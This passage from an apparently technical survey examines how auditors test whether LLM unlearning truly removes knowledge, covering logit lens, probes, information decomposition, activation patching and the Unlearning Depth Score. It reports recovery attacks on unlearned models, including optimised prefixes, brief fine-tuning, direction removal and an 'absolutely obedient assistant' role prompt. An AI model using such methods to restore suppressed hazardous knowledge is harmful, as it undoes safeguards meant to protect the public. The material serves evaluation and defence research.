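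A high probability in the middle layers does not show that the model uses the information. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore combines logit-lens readings with experiments that change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

### Early results on deleted facts

Patil, Hase and Bansal (*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, 2023) appear to have been the first to use the logit lens on deliberately deleted facts. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open-weight model, and deleted one fact at a time with two model-editing methods. ROME rewrites the MLP weights in one layer (layer 6 here), and MEMIT spreads the change over several (layers 5 to 7). In the standard setup, the edit trained the model to answer "dummy".

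Patil and colleagues then collected up to 20 candidate answers from the middle layers. One version of their attack took the highest-ranked words at each layer. Another took the words whose probability changed most between neighbouring layers, since the probability of a deleted answer often rises and then falls, as with "Lisbon" in model A. An attack succeeded if the right answer was among the candidates.

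This method recovered up to 38% of 587 facts deleted with ROME, and 18% with a single guess. With MEMIT and a different set of 454 facts, the success rate reached 89%. Some of these successes were probably luck, since 20 guesses at a country will sometimes include the right one, and the main results include no comparison with a model that never knew the facts. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the 18%, since each of those facts was recovered with only one guess.

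They also tried to defend against the attack by training the edited model to make the logit lens's predictions as uniform as possible in the chosen layers. With ROME, this cut the attack's success rate on the first set of facts to about 2%. But when they rephrased the questions and sampled 20 answers, they still recovered 28% of the facts. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developers trained a model before interpreting a logit lens result that shows no trace of a fact. If the training acted on the same middle-layer activations, that result may show only that the training met its objective.

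RMU also trains on middle-layer activations, although its loss does not use the logit lens. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to Zephyr-7B-beta and three altered versions of it, using WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. At every layer, they took the highest-scoring of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer. One of the altered versions had been trained to refuse hazardous questions using direct preference optimisation (DPO), an ordinary form of safety training.

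| Model | Accuracy at the output | Accuracy with the logit lens, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 48.2% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% |

In the original model, correct answers became readable at layer 19. After refusal training, the middle layers still held many answers that did not reach the output. The study's text gives 56% for this model, not 48.2%, which would make the gap between the middle layers and the output larger. NPO left a smaller gap and RMU almost none, and even these are slightly overstated because picking the best of many layers raises the score a little by chance.

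Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the knowledge from all three altered models using other tests, even though the lens results alone would suggest that RMU had removed it. The noise that RMU adds may prevent the model from getting as far as choosing a letter, which is all this version of the lens can detect.

### Editing different layers of a multilingual model

An answer can also vanish from the logit lens because unlearning has damaged the model. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) give an example in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. High-school chemistry, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, was the forget set, and history and law were the retain set. They then applied RMU to one layer at a time, using only English, Spanish and Portuguese text.

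Their target layers were 9 and 16. Both lie in a range, layers 8 to 23, where the model represents the same question similarly whatever language it is in. Li and colleagues expected that an edit there would carry over to languages they had not trained on. They used the logit lens to measure recall, meaning the probability of the correct answer:

| Edited layer | Forget recall, English | Forget recall, Hindi | Retain recall, English | Retain recall, Hindi |
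|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.39% | 25.42% | 32.30% | 30.05% |
| 2 | 1.38% | 0.53% | 31.70% | 3.47% |
| 9 (target) | 1.50% | 1.18% | 32.16% | 29.64% |
| 16 (target) | 2.41% | 1.11% | 32.25% | 29.77% |
| 30 | 29.42% | 25.40% | 32.29% | 30.04% |

Editing layer 2 scored slightly better than editing layer 9 on the forget set, but it did serious damage on the retain set. Hindi recall on history and law fell from 30.05% to 3.47%, and German recall fell from 30.71% to 12.77%. Early layers do the basic processing of each language, and the training had protected history and law only in English, Spanish and Portuguese. A model that can no longer answer history questions in Hindi will also fail chemistry questions in Hindi, so failing the chemistry questions is not evidence that it lost the chemistry.

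After the edit to layer 9, chemistry recall was close to zero in all seven languages, while recall on history and law barely changed. The effect depended on subject and hardly at all on language, as expected if an edit removes one body of knowledge. Accuracy at the output was consistent with this. On German history and law questions, it was 58% before unlearning, 1% after editing layer 2 and 49% after editing layer 9. Editing layer 30 was ineffective, and the model still answered 86% of the English chemistry questions correctly.

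Recall fell to 1.5%, which is too low to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that editing the target layers removed the model's knowledge of chemistry. Before the fine-tuning that taught the model these questions, it gave the correct English chemistry answer a probability of 23.04%, close to guessing among four options. A model that had lost only its chemistry should return to about that level. At 1.5%, the activations no longer favour any of the four options, which RMU's noise could cause even if the weights still held the knowledge.

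Li and colleagues also do not say which layer these figures describe. They planned to take readings at layer 9 and at the final layer. The figures almost certainly do not come from layer 9, because editing layer 16 changed them and an edit cannot affect earlier layers. If they come from the final layer, they add little to a test of the model's answers. So although the results distinguish targeted unlearning from general damage, they cannot show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

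### Training a probe

The logit lens can only find information that lines up with the output matrix. A probe learns for itself which directions matter. In its most common form, the linear probe, it computes

$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $h$ is an activation and $y$ is the property to predict, for example whether a proposed answer is true. The auditor collects activations with known labels, adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions fit, and then tests the probe on examples it has not seen. Usually each layer gets its own probe.

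In the three-number example, unlearning moved the activations for 1948 and 1949 to $(5, 2, 3)$ and $(5, -2, 3)$. A probe with weights $(0, 1, 0)$ and $b = 0$ would give a probability of 1948 of 88% for the first and 12% for the second, so it would still distinguish the years. If unlearning had turned both activations into $(1, 0, 0)$, the same probe would give 50% for each, and no other probe could do better at that layer.

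In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained probes on "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that two other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books, using text with the books' distinctive terms replaced by generic ones. Those two researchers had devised a measure of how much Harry Potter content a model adds when it continues a passage, and the unlearned model scored 77% below the original on it.

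Lynch and colleagues used 1,239 trivia questions, each with two possible answers, and probed the residual stream at the last token. The questions came in an easy version, with an implausible wrong answer, and a hard version, with a plausible one. On easy questions, probes picked the right answer about as accurately in the unlearned model as in the original. On hard questions, they were slightly less accurate in the unlearned model. In both cases the probes were more accurate than the original model's own answers.

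They also tried probes that learn without labels, which look for a direction that gives opposite values to an answer and its alternative. These probes did similarly well on the easy questions in both models, but their accuracy varied widely between layers in the unlearned model. On the hard questions they were barely as accurate as the models' own answers, so the evidence for surviving knowledge comes mostly from the probes trained with labels.

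How much knowledge survives inside a model may depend on which parts are trained. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, restricted training to the components that look up facts, and tested this on sports facts and CounterFact, a standard collection of factual statements. Some of these localised edits disrupted the model's latent knowledge more than any other method they compared. Editing the lookup components also made the knowledge harder to relearn. Choosing components mainly because they preserve the model's outputs was less effective.

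### When the probe supplies the knowledge

A probe trained with labels can learn the facts from those labels. The residual stream of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers per token, so a linear probe has 4,096 weights and a constant. It can almost always fit any set of yes-or-no labels, even random ones, for up to 4,097 examples. Lynch and colleagues had only 1,239 questions, so a probe could score high on its training questions even if the model no longer contained the facts, and its accuracy is informative only on questions it was not trained on.

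A probe can do well even on unseen questions without detecting knowledge if the answers follow a pattern. The easy wrong answers in the trivia set were less related to Harry Potter than the right ones. A probe could learn to prefer whichever answer sounded more like Harry Potter, and it might then do well on a model that had never been trained on the books. Lynch and colleagues had no such model for comparison. Their probes outperformed the original model's answers, which could mean that the model held knowledge it did not use in its answers or that the probes had learned a shortcut.

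*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* tests this problem directly, although with fine-tuning instead of probes. The researchers used Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known about TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors and tested it on other questions from the set. Its accuracy improved significantly. Since learning about one invented person should reveal nothing about another, TOFU evidently contains patterns that help a model guess.

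The same researchers showed that a prompt can supply knowledge too. One published attack raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55% with an optimised prefix of 100 tokens. The researchers estimated that a prefix of that length can carry about 1,500 bits, and that encoding enough correct answers to score 55% would take about 1,430. To test this in practice, they optimised a prefix on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that had memorised the test. Adding the prefix to the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They recommend that evaluators publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add.

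The best control for a probe is to train and test it in exactly the same way on a retain model. Suppose a probe scores 95% on unseen facts with the original model, 80% with the unlearned model and 72% with the retain model. Scoring 72% requires no knowledge of the forget set, so the original model's real advantage was 23 points, of which the unlearned model keeps 8, or about a third. Without the retain model, an auditor would compare the 80% with the 50% expected from guessing and greatly overestimate the residual knowledge.

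Retain models are rarely available for knowledge from pretraining. An auditor can instead choose facts that do not help predict one another, as Deeb and Roger did with the years of historical events. This guards against a probe that learns shortcuts, but the probe can still miss knowledge that the model has.

### Measuring the information both models share

A probe's accuracy shows what an auditor can read from one model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, instead ask how much information the original and unlearned models have in common. Let $Y$ be 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it does not, and let $B$ and $U$ be the activations that the text produces in the original and the unlearned model. The information about $Y$ in each model then splits into two parts:

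$$I(Y; B) = I_{\text{uniq}}^{B} + I_{\cap}, \qquad I(Y; U) = I_{\text{uniq}}^{U} + I_{\cap}.$$

The shared part, $I_\cap$, counts as residual knowledge because it was in the original model and remains in the unlearned one. The part found only in the original, $I_{\text{uniq}}^{B}$, counts as unlearned knowledge. If half the texts come from the forget set, knowing for certain whether a text belongs to it provides one bit of information. If the original model contains that full bit and the unlearned model shares 0.3 bits of it, the residual knowledge is 0.3 bits and the unlearned knowledge is 0.7 bits.

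To estimate the shared part, Goel and colleagues train two linear probes together, $f_1$ on the original model's activations and $f_2$ on the unlearned model's. Both try to predict $Y$, but they must give the same prediction for every text:

$$I_\cap = H(Y) - \min_{f_1, f_2}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H_{f_1}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y \mid U)\right].$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before looking at any activations, and the two terms in brackets are the probes' prediction errors, measured in the same units. If a text's membership in the forget set can be predicted only from the original model's activations, $f_2$ cannot match a confident prediction by $f_1$, so that information does not count as shared. In practice, a penalty for disagreement replaces the strict rule. Goel and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound, since better probes might find more shared information.

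They tested five unlearning methods on TOFU with models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. These are the results for Llama 8B, with the two kinds of information added up in the last column:

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
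| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

SimNPO and RMU had almost the same forget quality, but SimNPO left nearly twice as much residual information. The methods ranked in the same order for Gemma and Qwen, and on MUSE, a benchmark built from BBC news articles and Harry Potter material. The retrained model, a control that Lynch and colleagues lacked, scored almost zero, which shows that the paired probes were not just picking up differences between the texts that any model would represent.

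The sums in the last column range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, but they should all be equal. By the definition above, unlearned and residual information add up to $I(Y; B)$, which depends only on the original model, and all five methods started from the same one. The estimates must therefore contain sizeable errors. The ranking may well be right, but a figure such as 0.41 bits is too uncertain to serve as a pass mark.

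In addition, $Y$ records only whether a text belongs to the forget set. A model could distinguish questions about a forgotten author from other questions without retaining any facts about the author's life, and "I don't know" training even requires it to make this distinction. Residual information about $Y$ is therefore different from residual knowledge of the facts. Goel and colleagues suggest testing for specific sensitive attributes in future work.

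The probes are also limited to the final hidden layer, where a suppressed answer is least likely to be visible. This could make RMU look better than it is, since Chen and colleagues found its trace in a middle layer. Goel and colleagues propose repeating their measurement layer by layer, which would show whether RMU's 0.08 bits holds in the other layers.

Despite these problems, the measure correlates with how easily attacks recover unlearned knowledge. Goel and colleagues attacked the unlearned models by fine-tuning them on a few harmless examples and by removing a direction from their activations. Residual information correlated with the success of the fine-tuning attack at 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model family, and with the success of the direction-removal attack at 0.45 to 0.56. A standard test that uses a model's output probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training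 data had a weaker correlation in every case, from 0.24 to 0.51.

Goel and colleagues also used the probes to block risky questions. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two probes assign to a question belonging to the forget set, its risk score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2)\left(1 - |p_1 - p_2|\right).$$

A question with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 scores 0.82, so the model declines to answer. One with 0.95 and 0.17 scores only 0.12, because the unlearned model no longer seems to recognise it. For the RMU version of Llama, declining high-risk questions raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered general usefulness only from 0.51 to 0.49. But computing $p_1$ requires running the original model on every question, so the developer would have to keep that model, which still contains the knowledge they meant to delete.

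## Swapping activations between models to test for recoverable knowledge

The logit lens and probes show what information an auditor can read from an activation, but not whether a language model could use it. Activation patching tests this by replacing an activation in one run with one from another run and measuring how the output changes. If the original model can still produce a forgotten answer from the unlearned model's activations, those activations probably contain the answer in a usable form. Unlike probing, patching doesn't train a classifier that could learn the facts from its labels. But if the model receiving the activations already contains the answer, it may produce the answer without getting it from them.

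### How patching works

Patching usually involves one model and two inputs. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "The Space Needle is located in". Researchers run the prompt once normally and once with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which stops the model from answering "Seattle". They then copy activations from the normal run into the noisy run, one layer at a time. If the model answers "Seattle" again, the copied activations carried information that the answer depends on.

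In what *Weight Patching* (2026) calls cross-model activation patching, the auditor runs the same text through the original and unlearned models, copies the residual stream at some layer from one to the other, and lets the receiving model finish the computation with its own remaining layers. This is possible because unlearning doesn't change the number of layers or the dimension of the residual stream.

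### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses cross-model patching to calculate the Unlearning Depth Score. The score runs from 0, if the knowledge is intact, to 1, if the unlearned model's activations are as uninformative as a retain model's. "Depth" refers to how far unlearning reaches into the network's layers, rather than changing only its output.

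The score covers only the part of each answer that states the fact. Lee and colleagues had a language model split the answers to the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set into an opening, such as "The author's full name is", and a factual part, such as "Hsiao Yun-Hwa". They then fed the whole correct answer to the models and recorded the log-probability of each token in the factual part, given the correct tokens before it. The models never write their own answers, so differences in wording can't affect the result.

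In stage 1, the auditor patches the retain model's activations into the original model. The patch replaces the residual stream after layer $l$, but only at the positions where the model predicts the factual part. If that part has $T$ tokens, $s_t$ is the original model's log-probability for token $t$ without a patch, and $s_{t,l}^{\text{ret}}$ is the log-probability with it, the average drop is

$$\Delta_l^{(1)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - s_{t,l}^{\text{ret}}\right).$$

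A large drop means the original model's activations at this layer hold something the retain model's lack. Lee and colleagues keep only the layers where $\Delta_l^{(1)}$ exceeds 0.05, which corresponds to a fall of about 5% in the typical token's probability, and treat smaller drops as noise. On average, about 11 of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B pass this threshold. For six of the 400 questions, no layer passes, and those questions are excluded from the score.

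Stage 2 repeats the procedure with activations from the unlearned model:

$$\Delta_l^{(2)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - s_{t,l}^{\text{unl}}\right).$$

If unlearning removed the fact from the activations at layer $l$, the unlearned model's activations should do as much harm as the retain model's, and the two drops should be about equal. If the fact is still there, the original model can decode it and the second drop should be close to zero. The erasure ratio for the layer is therefore

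$$r_l = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta_l^{(2)}}{\Delta_l^{(1)}},\ 0,\ 1\right),$$

where clipping turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. The score for one question is the average of these ratios over the set $K$ of layers that passed the threshold, weighted by the stage 1 drops:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_{l \in K}\Delta_l^{(1)}\, r_l}{\sum_{l \in K}\Delta_l^{(1)}}.$$

A model's score is the mean over all questions.

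Lee and colleagues checked the scale with models trained on only part of the forget set. A model trained without half of the authors in the forget set should score about 0.5. Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46. Models trained without a tenth of the authors scored between 0.10 and 0.15.

### A worked example

One of the forgotten facts is that an invented author writes "historical fiction". Lee and colleagues tested it on a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. They also calculated a logit-lens version of the score, using the original model's output matrix. These are the layers they print, numbered from 0 to 15:

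| Layer | Drop with retain model's activations | Drop with unlearned model's activations | Erasure ratio, patching | Erasure ratio, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | below threshold | – | – | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
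| Published score | | | 0.209 | 0.801 |

At layer 11, the retain model's activations cut the probability of a typical token in the phrase to 43% of its original value ($e^{-0.838}$). The unlearned model's activations cut it only to 92%. Multiplying each ratio by its weight gives back the second drop, after clipping, so the score for the printed layers is

$$\frac{0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436}{0.053 + 0.346 + 0.838 + 1.299 + 1.713} = \frac{0.862}{4.249} \approx 0.20.$$

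The published figure of 0.209 also uses layers that the table omits.

The logit lens gives almost the opposite result. From layer 7 to layer 13, it shows the phrase as completely erased, although the original model can decode it easily. Lee and colleagues explain this by a shift in the activations, which the original model's later layers can still process but its output matrix can't decode directly. The unclipped figures support this explanation. At layer 13, the logit-lens drop was 2.465 for the unlearned model and only 0.926 for the retain model. If the drop measured lost knowledge, the unlearned model would contain less knowledge of the author than the retain model, which was never trained on the author's name.

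After layer 15 only the output matrix remains, so patching and the logit lens become the same calculation and both give 0.254. At that point a typical token in the phrase still has 65% of its original probability, so the fact nearly reaches the output. The unlearned model probably avoids stating it by starting its answer with "I don't know", a step the test skips by supplying the answer's opening words. If so, a much simpler test that gives the unlearned model the same opening and checks the probability of "historical fiction" would probably have found this fact too, although patching adds evidence from the earlier layers.

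### Comparison with 19 other metrics

Lee and colleagues compared their score with 19 other metrics on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They tested each metric for faithfulness and robustness.

The faithfulness test used 30 models trained on data that included the forget set and 30 trained on data that did not. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair of models, one from each group, so guessing would give 0.5.

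To measure robustness, they made 150 unlearned models with eight methods and checked how stable each metric was under two changes. One was quantisation to 4 bits. If $m$ and $m'$ are the metric's values before and after, its stability is

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}.$$

The other change was relearning, in the form of one pass of training on the forget set. Here the standard is the retain model, which also learns something from that pass. If the metric changes by $\Delta_u$ for the unlearned model and by $\Delta_r$ for the retain model,

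$$R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_u - \Delta_r|}{|\Delta_u| + |\Delta_r|}.$$

Robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$, which is low if either of them is low. The table shows the four metrics that use the model's internals and two of the better ones that use only its output:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation ($Q$) | Relearning ($R$) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.932 |
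| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.879 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.721 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| Truth ratio (output only) | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.379 |
| Extraction strength (output only) | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.859 |

The truth ratio compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest correctly.

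The Unlearning Depth Score came first on both criteria. The logit lens did better here than the "historical fiction" example might suggest, and it is simpler to run.

CKA performed badly because it measures how a model arranges its activations across a whole set of prompts, and unlearning can change that arrangement without removing any facts. Lee and colleagues' scoring method probably made this worse. They measured how much unlearning closed the gap between the original model's CKA with the retain model and a perfect CKA of 1. The original and retain models are fine-tuned from the same starting point, so this gap may be tiny. If their CKA were 0.98, an accidental change of 0.005 would move the score by a quarter of its range.

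CKA's relearning score of 0.013 is close to the minimum of zero, which $R$ takes whenever the metric changes for only one of the two models or changes in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues attribute the low score to the large effect that even brief fine-tuning has on the overall arrangement of activations. CKA scored almost perfectly on quantisation, but stability alone is weak evidence of a good metric, since a metric that always gave the same number would score 1. Fisher information's main weakness was quantisation, which distorts the gradients this metric relies on.

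None of the 60 models in the faithfulness test had been through unlearning. The test therefore shows that the score can distinguish models that learned the facts from models that never saw them, but not that it is accurate for models in which the facts are partly removed or suppressed. The robustness test used unlearned models, but only those that kept at least 80% of the original model's usefulness and that the metric being tested classified as unlearned. Each metric was therefore tested on a different selection of models.

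Lee and colleagues suggest 0.77 as a pass mark because it best separated the two groups of 30. When they picked the best configuration of each of eight unlearning methods without using their score, only AltPO (0.816) and UNDIAL (0.871) passed. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions, altered to make the forgotten answer less likely. UNDIAL would rank first in an audit that looked only at activations, but it did very badly on tests that use output probabilities to guess whether a text was in the training data (0.091 out of 1, where 1 means the same result as the retain model).

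The score can also affect how developers tune a method. When Lee and colleagues included it in their selection criteria, they chose a higher learning rate for NPO, and NPO's score rose from 0.619 to 0.818.

### Differences between types of question

The average can hide large differences between facts. Lee and colleagues broke down the results for one model that had learned to answer "I don't know", using a simpler training method than the model in the worked example:

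| Type of fact | Questions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |
| All | 361 | 0.076 |

Apart from the 21 yes-or-no questions, the facts were almost fully intact. Those questions make up 6% of the set but account for nearly half of the overall score.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the training changes deeper layers for yes-or-no questions because "I don't know" works as a kind of negation of "yes", whereas it has no connection in meaning to a name or a title. The test's design could also explain the difference. In the answer to a yes-or-no question, the fact is the first word, exactly where the model was trained to start saying "I don't know". For most other questions, the test supplies the opening words of the answer and measures the model's activations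 after them. The difference may therefore depend more on where the fact appears in the answer than on the type of fact. Moving the "yes" to later in the sentence would test this.

### When the receiving model already knows the answer

The original model can produce every fact in the forget set, so it might complete a fact on its own after the patch. Kim and colleagues raise this objection to earlier patching experiments. It also applies to the Unlearning Depth Score because the patch covers only the positions where the model predicts the factual part of the answer. The original model's later layers can still attend to the author's name in the question and retrieve the genre from there.

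Stage 1 controls for much of this. If the original model could restore the answer whatever activations it received, the retain model's activations would cause no drop either, and the layer would fall below the threshold. But the control can fail if the retain model's activations at some layer already favour a wrong genre, such as crime, while the unlearned model's favour none. The original model would then have to override a wrong answer in stage 1 but only supply a missing one in stage 2. The drop in stage 2 would be smaller, and the score would count the difference as residual knowledge even if the unlearned model had lost the fact.

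Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by using a retain model as the receiver. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and trained the retain model without 5% of its authors. On its own, the retain model correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in the forgotten answers, since many of them are ordinary words that follow from the grammar. With a single activation patched in from the model trained on all of TOFU, it predicted 100%. The retain model's own layers could not have supplied the missing facts, so those facts must have come from the patch. The layer at which patching began to work reliably varied widely from token to token, which is a reason to test every layer.

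Kim and colleagues used this experiment to design an unlearning method, not to audit one. An auditor could patch an unlearned model's activations into a retain model in the same way. Any improvement over the retain model's 61% would be evidence of residual knowledge, without the doubt about which model supplied it.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, patched in the opposite direction, from the original model into unlearned ones. They used three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B-beta, made with RMU, SimNPO and ELM. Like RMU, ELM edits only a few layers. With the original model's activations in place, all three regained almost all of the original's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. A control experiment showed that the answers came from the patch. When the original model was given the answer options in a different order, the unlearned model output the letter that was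 correct in the original model's ordering, not its own. The experiment shows that the unlearned models' later layers can still express an answer they receive. This would also be true of a model that had lost the knowledge, so the recovered accuracy doesn't prove that the knowledge survived.

To test what knowledge the unlearned models retained, Sharma and Trivedi needed a method that didn't use the original model. They calculated the average difference between an unlearned model's activations on biology questions and on general questions, then removed that direction. This recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy for RMU and over a third for ELM, while removing random directions had no effect. At least some of the knowledge was still available in those models, but much less than the patching results alone suggest.

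### What the score can miss

Noise such as RMU's can also make activations undecodable, so a high Unlearning Depth Score does not prove that knowledge was removed. RMU's best configuration scored 0.667 on TOFU, but even a higher score would not show whether the facts are still in the weights.

A low score is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the original model can use the activations. The unlearned model may not be able to, because its later layers have also changed. That inability may be enough protection if people can only use the model through a company's interface, but not if its weights are published.

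Clipping the erasure ratio at 1 hides damage to the unlearned model. Suppose the retain model's activations cause a drop of 1. An unlearned model whose activations also cause a drop of 1 has matched the standard, while one whose activations cause a drop of 6 is probably seriously damaged, but both get a ratio of 1. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend checking general abilities alongside the score. Reporting the ratios before clipping would also help.

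The scale requires a retain model. Without one, an auditor can run stage 2 alone and average the drops over all layers and questions. Lee and colleagues found that this average ranks their 150 models in almost the same order as the full score (Spearman correlation 0.994). It has no upper reference point, so the auditor can tell which of two models changed more but not whether either changed enough, and the pass mark of 0.77 no longer applies. The high correlation also comes from models all trained to forget the same facts, and it may not hold where methods differ more in how much noise they add.

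Lee and colleagues validated the score only on the TOFU benchmark, whose answers contain short facts that are easy to separate from the surrounding words. Hazardous knowledge often consists of procedures and chains of reasoning, where it is unclear which tokens an auditor should patch.

### Perturbing activations with ActPert

The auditor can also change activations without a second model. *ActPert*, a method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, works on the unlearned model alone. The auditor takes a question such as "Who are Harry Potter's two best friends?" and makes $n$ copies with slight random noise in the vectors for "Harry Potter". If $A_k$ is the activation at layer $k$ for the normal question and $\hat{A}_k^{(i)}$ the activation for the $i$-th noisy copy, the perturbation is

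$$\delta_k = A_k - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{A}_k^{(i)}.$$

The auditor then adds $\delta_k$ to the model's activations while the model generates its answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say the aim is to make the model treat a sensitive question as harmless. Judging by the formula, though, adding the difference between the normal and noisy versions should instead strengthen whatever the name contributes. Either way, if the model answers correctly only after the change, that would suggest the knowledge was there but blocked.

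They compared ActPert with prompts and optimised suffixes meant to get around the block. The scores below give the share of the reference answer that the response reproduces in the right order:

| Model and unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | With ActPert | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 30 real people, gradient ascent | 0.794 | 0.274 | 0.538 | 0.437 |
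| Llama 3 8B, 30 real people, refusal training | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.525 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3 8B, 30 real people, NPO | 0.794 | 0.869 | 0.941 | 0.861 |
| Llama 2 7B, two TOFU authors, gradient ascent | 0.726 | 0.503 | 0.590 | 0.555 |
| Llama 2 7B, ten TOFU authors, NPO | 0.732 | 0.264 | 0.266 | 0.304 |
| "Who's Harry Potter" | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.650 | 0.779 |

ActPert worked best after gradient ascent. For refusal training and the Harry Potter model, instructing the model to play an absolutely obedient assistant recovered considerably more than ActPert did, and it requires no access to activations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not consistently beat the alternatives.

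The NPO model scored higher on real people after unlearning than before, so there was no apparent loss to recover, but ActPert still raised its score. The score can therefore rise for reasons other than recovered knowledge, for example because a longer response has more chances to include the right words.

Some of the gains could also be due to chance. The test on two TOFU authors had only 16 questions, so one more correct answer would add 0.06, and the whole gain was 0.09. The method is sensitive to its settings too. On the same 16 questions, applying it at layer 6 instead of layer 12 lowered the score to 0.394, and using four times as much noise lowered it to 0.302. Both are well below the unlearned model's score of 0.503 without the method.

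### Measuring the influence of each word with unPact

An auditor who can't reach the activations can intervene on the prompt instead. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, remove one token at a time and measure how this affects the probability of the answer. Their method, unPact, defines the contribution of token $x_i$ in prompt $x$ to answer $y$ as

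$$C(x_i, y) = \text{LP}(x, y) - \text{LP}(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y),$$

where LP is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If removing "Scotland" from a question lowers this average from −0.5 to −2.0, "Scotland" contributes 1.5. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the key tokens, and the auditor compares them before and after unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues applied unPact to three models and six unlearning methods. On questions about BBC news articles, the key tokens stayed largely the same in 69.6% of cases when the unlearned model still answered correctly, but in only 35.4% when it did not. The gap was smaller for the Harry Potter books (49.6% and 28.2%) and smallest for WMDP's biology questions (24.3% and 18.0%). They conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on the important words. But they calculate the key tokens for whatever answer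 each model gives, and a different answer will naturally depend on different words. The shift in focus could therefore result from the wrong answer instead of causing it.

Their second experiment is more informative because it tests whether restoring the focus restores the answer. They added a sentence to the prompt naming the original model's key tokens, such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern." The added words come from the question or are simple question words, so they don't reveal the answer. This recovered an average of 51.2% of the forgotten answers for news, 30.7% for the books and 54.4% for WMDP, compared with 33.8%, 15.3% and 31.3% from sampling several answers to the unchanged question.

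Luck could still explain part of the recovery. Zhang and colleagues tried different subsets of the key tokens for each question, and five key tokens allow 31 different prompts. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that changes its guess from prompt to prompt would soon pick the right one. Luck is less likely to explain the results for news and the books, because the model has to write out the answer. Running the same prompts on a retain model would measure the effect of luck.

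## Finding which neurons and stored vectors changed

Activation patching can miss a fact that the weights still hold. Comparing individual neurons gives an auditor more direct evidence about the weights, because every MLP neuron has a fixed output vector that it adds to the residual stream when it fires. If unlearning changes that vector, it has altered something the model stored, but if it only stops the neuron from firing, the vector remains and later training could bring it back into use.

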